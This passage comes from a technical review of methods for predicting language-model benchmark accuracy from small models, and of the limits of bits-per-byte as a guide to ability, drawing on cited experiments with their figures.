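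Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average relative error was 1.96%. Two-step forecasts for the same models had an average error of 6.35% with an S-curve relating loss to accuracy and 6.67% with a straight line. Krajewski and colleagues attribute these larger errors to first-step errors carrying over into the second step.

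This is good evidence that a simple direct formula can work, but the comparison is narrow. The paper describes its averages as covering all twelve benchmarks, but the 1.96% matches the average for only five: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, PIQA and the science test SciQ. The direct formula's average error over all twelve was 4.72%, with errors of 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on a programming benchmark. MMLU is not among the twelve.

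The results also don't apply to the letter format, because the scores on those five benchmarks come from a form of cloze ranking that uses length-corrected likelihoods of the answer texts. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The formula therefore can't predict when a model that is still guessing will start to improve.

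Some of the two-step forecasts' error on the large models could come from a worse fit to the small models rather than from accumulated error. In Krajewski and colleagues' averages, the direct formula explained 98.6% of the variation among the small models, compared with 97.4% for the two-step method with an S-curve, although they write that two-step methods often fit the small models better than the direct formula and then failed on the large ones.

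Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a direct forecast, by merging their two formulas into one. For the 7B model, this raised the relative error from 1.3% to 5.6% on MMLU and from 16.9% to 21.7% on ARC-Challenge. But the merged formula has seven constants fitted to only 16 data points, while the formula Krajewski and colleagues used has two constants. The number of constants may matter more than whether the forecast goes through BPB.

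The forecasts also differed in difficulty. The two OLMo 2 models that Bhagia and colleagues predicted took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest small model, and they had far more training tokens per parameter than any of the small models. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 6.7 in compute. When they extended their formula to cover different ratios of tokens to parameters, the average error on new models was 6.4%, close to the 5.9% and 6.1% averages for Bhagia and colleagues' two-step forecasts. No published test compares the methods with equal care on the same models and over the same range of compute.

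Both methods worked under similar conditions, with the question format and data mixture held fixed and the small models already clearly above chance. Accuracy can be predictable under those conditions with or without BPB. But they are easy to violate. For example, when Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

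A third approach replaces fixed formulas with a neural network. The network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped scaling laws. Because it uses accuracy from early in a run, it is better suited to predicting how the run will continue than to deciding whether to start one.

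### Modelling each question separately

Truong and colleagues forecast performance on individual questions and then average the results. They use item response theory, a method from human testing that gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty z. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d × (θ − z)))

where d measures how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. If d is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. If its ability rises to 2, the chances become 88% and 50%. Truong and colleagues found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so they extend that line to a larger model and calculate its expected score on every question.

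The method was tested on the *DataDecide* models. The difficulty of each question was estimated from the answers of models trained on five data mixtures. For the other 20 mixtures, the method used only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate each model's ability, then predicted which mixtures would give the highest accuracy at one billion parameters. The best version used the probability each model assigned to the correct answer instead of whether it answered correctly.

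On MMLU and both ARC benchmarks, this version ranked the mixtures about as well as a two-step forecast of the correct answer's probability. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa, but showed no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande. The test covers only the order of the mixtures, so it doesn't show how many points off a forecast would be.

Truong and colleagues attribute the three failures to questions that are too similar in difficulty, and they describe BoolQ and HellaSwag as extremely noisy. Noise is a doubtful explanation for the HellaSwag failure, because HellaSwag had the smallest variation in BPB between checkpoints of the ten benchmarks that Bhagia and colleagues measured. Small models also ranked recipes well on HellaSwag in the earlier experiments with continuous scores. The HellaSwag failure more likely comes from the method or from using only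 50 questions.

The method can also predict performance on one benchmark from results on another. Truong and colleagues estimated ability from ARC-Easy alone and used it to predict the curve on ARC-Challenge. This could be useful when small models do poorly on the harder benchmark. But the method needs earlier models' answers to both sets of questions, so it doesn't work for a new benchmark. Question difficulties measured in one format also may not apply in another.

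### When the small models score near zero

Most of these methods require small models to already have some success on the benchmark, and on hard benchmarks they often don't. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers had not tested earlier forecasting methods on tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the benchmark easier by degrees. They give the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Even weak models then get some answers right, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the amount of help H increases. The researchers fit one S-shaped curve to compute and help together, then set H to 0 to predict a larger model's score without help.

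They tested this on GSM8K with models trained with up to 10^20 operations, which scored close to zero without help. The stronger model had the solution in its prompt. A model trained with 1,000 times as much compute scored 25.9%, and the method's prediction was within 3 points of that. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks of mathematics and difficult exam questions, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without.

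van Adrichem and colleagues tested written answers, not letter choices. Hints about the content may do little for a small model that can't yet answer with letters. Practice questions that teach the format, like those Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, address that problem more directly.

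## What a lower bits-per-byte does not establish

A smooth fall in BPB shows that a model assigns increasing probability to the correct answers. This doesn't establish that the model is also getting better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, which is the conclusion developers usually want to draw.

### Equal scores, different choices

Here are three invented models answering the earlier question about Earth's core.

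| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "iron" (correct) | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Probability of "magma" | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| Probability of "basalt", and of "quartz" | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/16 |
| All four options together | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| BPB of "iron" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Option the model prefers | Magma | Iron | Magma |

Models X and Y have the same BPB, but only Y ranks iron above magma. Z has the lowest BPB of the three but still ranks magma higher.

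*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* explains such cases by splitting the loss on the correct answer. If each option has only one wording, the split is

loss = −log2(total probability of the options) − log2(correct answer's share of that total)

The paper calls the two parts the format term and the decision term. Accuracy depends only on how the model divides its probability among the options, which the format term does not measure. Between X and Z, the format term falls from 2 bits to 1 while the decision term stays at 2 bits. A model that improved this way would learn that the core consists of some material, but not which one.

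The paper measured both terms for 49 published models that differ mainly in their tokenizers, on four benchmarks and with both letters and answer texts. In every case, the format term accounted for more than half of the differences in BPB. With answer texts, the decision term accounted for between 3% and 46%. It should account for more on a scaling curve, where the models usually share a tokenizer and differ in size or training. The accurate MMLU forecasts from BPB suggest that it does.

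The same paper compared BPB with test scores for 85 models trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. If lower BPB reliably meant better scores, the correlations would be close to −1. They were −0.30 on GSM8K, −0.28 and −0.22 on two programming benchmarks, and +0.02 on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Noise in the test scores weakens these correlations, but BLiMP had the least noisy scores and the weakest correlation.

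### The effect of confidence

A more accurate model can also have a higher loss because it is more confident when it is wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simplified case with two options, in which a model always gives its preferred option the same probability c. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, its average loss on the correct answer is

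loss = −a × log2(c) − (1 − a) × log2(1 − c)

A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a loss of 0.88 bits, while a model that is right 75% of the time but always 95% confident has a higher loss of 1.14 bits. The overconfident model would need to be right 81% of the time to match the other model's loss.

To see whether this happens in training, Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to say whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, lower loss went with better performance (correlation −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the worst losses. The task is artificial, so we can't use the result to estimate the effect on MMLU, but it suggests that loss is a less reliable guide to performance when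 the test differs a lot from the training text.

### One answer in several wordings

BPB scores one exact wording of the answer, although a model could express the same answer in other ways. A model's probabilities for all possible texts add up to 1, so correct wordings compete with each other for probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it ranked "USA" above "Canada" but "U.S. of A." below it.

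The "whirlpool bath" answer mentioned earlier is their main example, from a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. Suppose two models both give an 80% probability to the answer being some kind of bath. One gives the exact text "whirlpool bath" a probability of 1/128, and the other, which was trained on more text about spas, gives it 1/8. The losses are 7 and 3 bits over 14 bytes, or 0.50 and 0.21 BPB, and the difference is due entirely to the wording.

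Holtzman and colleagues tested how much this competition affects accuracy on COPA, the benchmark about causes and effects. They reversed the questions so that the model compared the probability of the same effect given each cause, rather than the probability of each cause given the effect. The scored text is then identical for both options, so their wordings no longer compete. In one example, GPT-3 assigned log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 to "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM", two equally good explanations for a bar closing. In the reversed version, the log-probability of the bar closing was about −12 given either explanation.

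They conclude that competition is the main reason ranking by plain probability does worse than PMI, the correction that compares an answer's probability with and without the question. Their figures support this only weakly. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, reversing the questions raised average accuracy under plain probability by only 0.7 points, while PMI raised it by 2.9 points on the original questions. Reversal helped four models and hurt three. Reversal also makes some questions less natural, which could hide part of its benefit.

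Competition between different wordings of the same answer affects accuracy less than it affects BPB. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), it can't change a model's choice if the total probability of all texts outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the correct option has probability 0.50, the best distractor has 0.30 and texts outside the options have 0.15, the correct option would still win even if the whole 0.15 belonged to rewordings of the distractor. BPB rises whenever probability moves from the listed wording to another, however large the gap between the options.

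Log-likelihood is attractive because a model gets the best expected score only by matching the true probabilities of the exact texts. *Tokenizer Myths* proves that any score with this property depends on how a model divides probability among wordings of the same answer, so no adjustment can remove this sensitivity without losing the property.

### Learning the style of a benchmark

If wording affects BPB, training on text that is worded like the benchmark could lower BPB without teaching the model any of the answers. Exam answers have a recognisable style, with short noun phrases and definitions that start without an article. A data mixture with more quiz pages could therefore look better on BPB than one with more textbooks.

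The effect could be large. Suppose that practice with the style makes every MMLU option eight times as probable. The model's choices, and so its accuracy, would stay the same, but the loss on each correct answer would fall by 3 bits. Correct MMLU answers average 44 bytes, so BPB would fall by about 0.07 on an answer of that length. For a model at the level of the 7B model in Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts, their MMLU curve would convert that drop into a predicted accuracy gain of about five points.

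No published experiment seems to have measured this by changing only the style of the training text. A direct test would train some copies of a model on exam-style questions and answers about unrelated subjects, train others on the same material in ordinary prose, and compare their BPB and cloze accuracy on MMLU. The nearest evidence is from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that newer models scored only 0.8 points higher than older ones on MMLU under cloze ranking at equal compute, though the newer models had probably trained on more question-and-answer text. But they measured accuracy, which doesn't change when the probabilities of all the options rise by the same factor, so the effect on BPB could still be large.

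For the same model, the loss depends strongly on which correct text the evaluator scores. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) compared a one-billion-parameter model's loss on the reference answers of five reasoning benchmarks with its loss on explanations written by a much stronger model. The average loss was 74.7% lower on the explanations. They attribute this to the explanations being more like the continuous prose in the model's training data, but the explanations also contain more intermediate steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

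### Long answers and rBridge

Most of the text in a long answer may have little to do with whether the answer is right. Suppose a worked solution contains ten connecting words and one number that decides the result. Raising the probability of each connecting word from 1/4 to 1/2 saves 10 bits in total, while raising the probability of the number from 1/16 to 1 saves only 4.

Errors also become harder to detect from BPB as the text gets longer. A wrong digit that adds 10 bits of loss raises BPB by 5 on a two-byte answer but by only 0.05 on a 200-byte solution. Veličković and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a common class of models. If such a model can copy one endless sequence with complete certainty, it copies some other sequences incorrectly even though its average loss on them approaches zero as they get longer.

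Koh and colleagues try to correct for both style and unimportant text with a method called rBridge. A strong model first writes out its reasoning for each question. The small model then reads that reasoning, and the evaluator multiplies its loss on each token by a weight:

weighted loss = −log(small model's probability for the token) × w

The weight w is the strong model's probability for that piece of text, averaged over letters because the two models may use different tokenizers, and rescaled to between 0 and 1. The idea is that a strong model assigns lower probability to line breaks and phrasing than to the steps the solution needs.

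In the main test, Koh and colleagues compared checkpoints of a 1B and a 13B model trained on the same data, one for every 250 billion tokens up to 3,750 billion. They then predicted the 13B model's accuracy from the 1B model's scores. The averages over six benchmarks were:

| Score from the 1B model | R² of the fit | Average error on held-out points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 3.7 points |
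| Loss on the benchmark's own answer | 0.49 | 5.2 points |
| Loss on the strong model's reasoning | 0.87 | 1.5 points |
| rBridge | 0.87 | 1.4 points |

Nearly all of the improvement came from scoring a different text, and very little came from the weights. Any score that improves steadily with training also has an advantage in this test, because the larger model's accuracy was rising over the same period.

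Choosing between data recipes is a harder test. On the 25 *DataDecide* recipes, rBridge scores from models with fewer than 100 million parameters put 80.8% of the pairs in the same order as accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters, averaged over ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. The older scores, including the probability of the correct answer, needed at least 100 times as much compute to match rBridge's decision accuracy. Koh and colleagues put the cost of generating the reasoning at under $10 per benchmark, but the method also requires the strong model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Koh and colleagues also kept reasoning that led to wrong answers.

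### Eighty scores instead of one

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026) evaluates a candidate model on an expert's written solution. The method needs only the solution's text, so the expert can be a person or a commercial model. The candidate model reads the last 1,000 tokens without generating anything. At each token, the evaluator records ten statistics, such as the loss, the rank of the expert's token, and whether that token is among the model's five most probable. Combining each statistic with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as by rarity, gives 80 scores.

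One test ranked 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six difficult benchmarks. A formula combining all 80 scores had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the best single score, 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.33 for rBridge. The comparison somewhat favors the formula, because the researchers fitted it to known results on four of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two, with many of the same models in both steps. Models that do well on four reasoning benchmarks tend to do well on two more, and neither web loss nor rBridge used the results on the first four.

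For choosing pretraining data, a single score ranked over 85% of the *DataDecide* pairs correctly at about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. The score measures how often the expert's token is among the model's top five, with common tokens counting for more. Accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. But the researchers picked this score from the 80 after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance should expect to rank fewer pairs correctly.

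The third test used the first 80,000 training steps of one seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. With the new scores, the typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 using loss on web text and 5.5 using compute. On MMLU, the error with the new scores was 0.1 points. The test didn't include BPB on the correct answer, so it can't show whether the new scores predict accuracy better than it does.

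Calculating the scores takes little compute, but choosing among them is difficult. In the paper, no score was best everywhere, and choosing one requires accuracy results from related benchmarks or earlier models.

### Predicting written solutions

Plain likelihood can still be informative about long answers. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used it to predict how often models solve mathematics problems in writing. They took eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with several checkpoints each, and had them attempt 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from the harder MATH. For each checkpoint, they averaged the probability of the benchmark's reference solutions and fitted

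−log(pass rate) = E + K × (−log(average probability))^κ

The pass rate is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. E, K and κ are constants for a given k.

On GSM8K, the constants barely changed when the researchers fitted them only to models that had used about 100,000 times less compute than the largest. Formulas based on compute, or on parameters and tokens, needed models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the largest model's compute. On MATH, the exponent κ was stable over a factor of only about 100, a shorter range than the compute formula's.

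Stable constants didn't lead to better forecasts. All three formulas predicted the largest model's performance about equally well, though the likelihood-based formula was slightly more accurate for few attempts and slightly less accurate for many. A developer who wants a forecast before training must first predict the larger model's likelihood, which adds another source of error.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the relationship is puzzling, because a problem has a huge number of valid solutions and the formula uses the likelihood of only one. They also leave open whether the relationship would survive "heavy optimization pressure". This matters for BPB because a developer who searches for the data mixture with the lowest BPB may find mixtures that improve the wording of answers more than the model's ability to reach them.

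### Conversational and reasoning models

BPB suits base models because they continue the text, and a bare answer is a natural continuation after "Answer:". A model trained for conversation may start with "The answer is" or repeat the question. If it starts with a bare answer only 1% of the time, the loss rises by 6.6 bits. For "iron", which has four bytes, this adds 1.7 BPB even if the model is certain of the answer. The penalty applies to all the options, so it may leave cloze accuracy unchanged.

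The likelihood of an immediate answer is an even less suitable measure for models that reason before answering, because they have learned not to answer immediately and the answer may come hundreds of tokens later. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), Qwen3-8B used all 256 of its allowed tokens on reasoning and never reached an answer.

Verma also shows that measuring probabilities at the wrong position can make a score badly misleading, though this test used answer letters rather than BPB. The same Qwen3-14B model answered 1,000 MMLU questions under four setups. When it wrote its answers in the chat format, it scored 77.2% without worked examples and 75.2% with them. It scored 75.8% when Verma compared the probabilities of the options after a plain prompt with five examples. When Verma compared letter probabilities at the first position of a chat reply, it scored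 21.1%, about what a model would get by always choosing A.

A similar comparison on other models gave a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so the size of the gap depends on the model. Verma didn't isolate the cause. The 75.8% result shows that likelihood scoring can still work on a model trained for conversation if the prompt suits it. Verma didn't test whether a plain prompt would also make BPB on answer text comparable between base and conversational models.

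### Bits-per-byte as an instrument for pretraining

Developers who use BPB can reply that they use it to compare small base models that share a tokenizer and a prompt, not to measure ability. They then check the result against accuracy at a larger scale. The Olmo 3 team works this way. Magnusson et al. and Koh et al. also judged their small-model scores by how well they predicted the accuracy of larger models.

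This answers many of the objections. Differences between tokenizers disappear, and a style effect doesn't distort the comparison if it is equal for every recipe. It also doesn't matter that BPB is unsuitable for chat models, because the recipes are compared before chat training.

But the check is usually incomplete, because a developer normally trains only the winning recipe at full size, so a better recipe wrongly rejected on BPB is never tested again. Magnusson and colleagues could detect such mistakes only because they trained all 25 recipes up to the target size of just one billion parameters.

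A small model trained on quiz-style text could learn the wording of answers, which would lower its BPB. A large model trained on the same text could learn to choose letters, which would raise its letter accuracy. Both scores would improve even if neither model had learned more about the subjects. Scoring the large model on cloze accuracy or written answers would be a better check on this particular error, because neither requires it to answer by letter.
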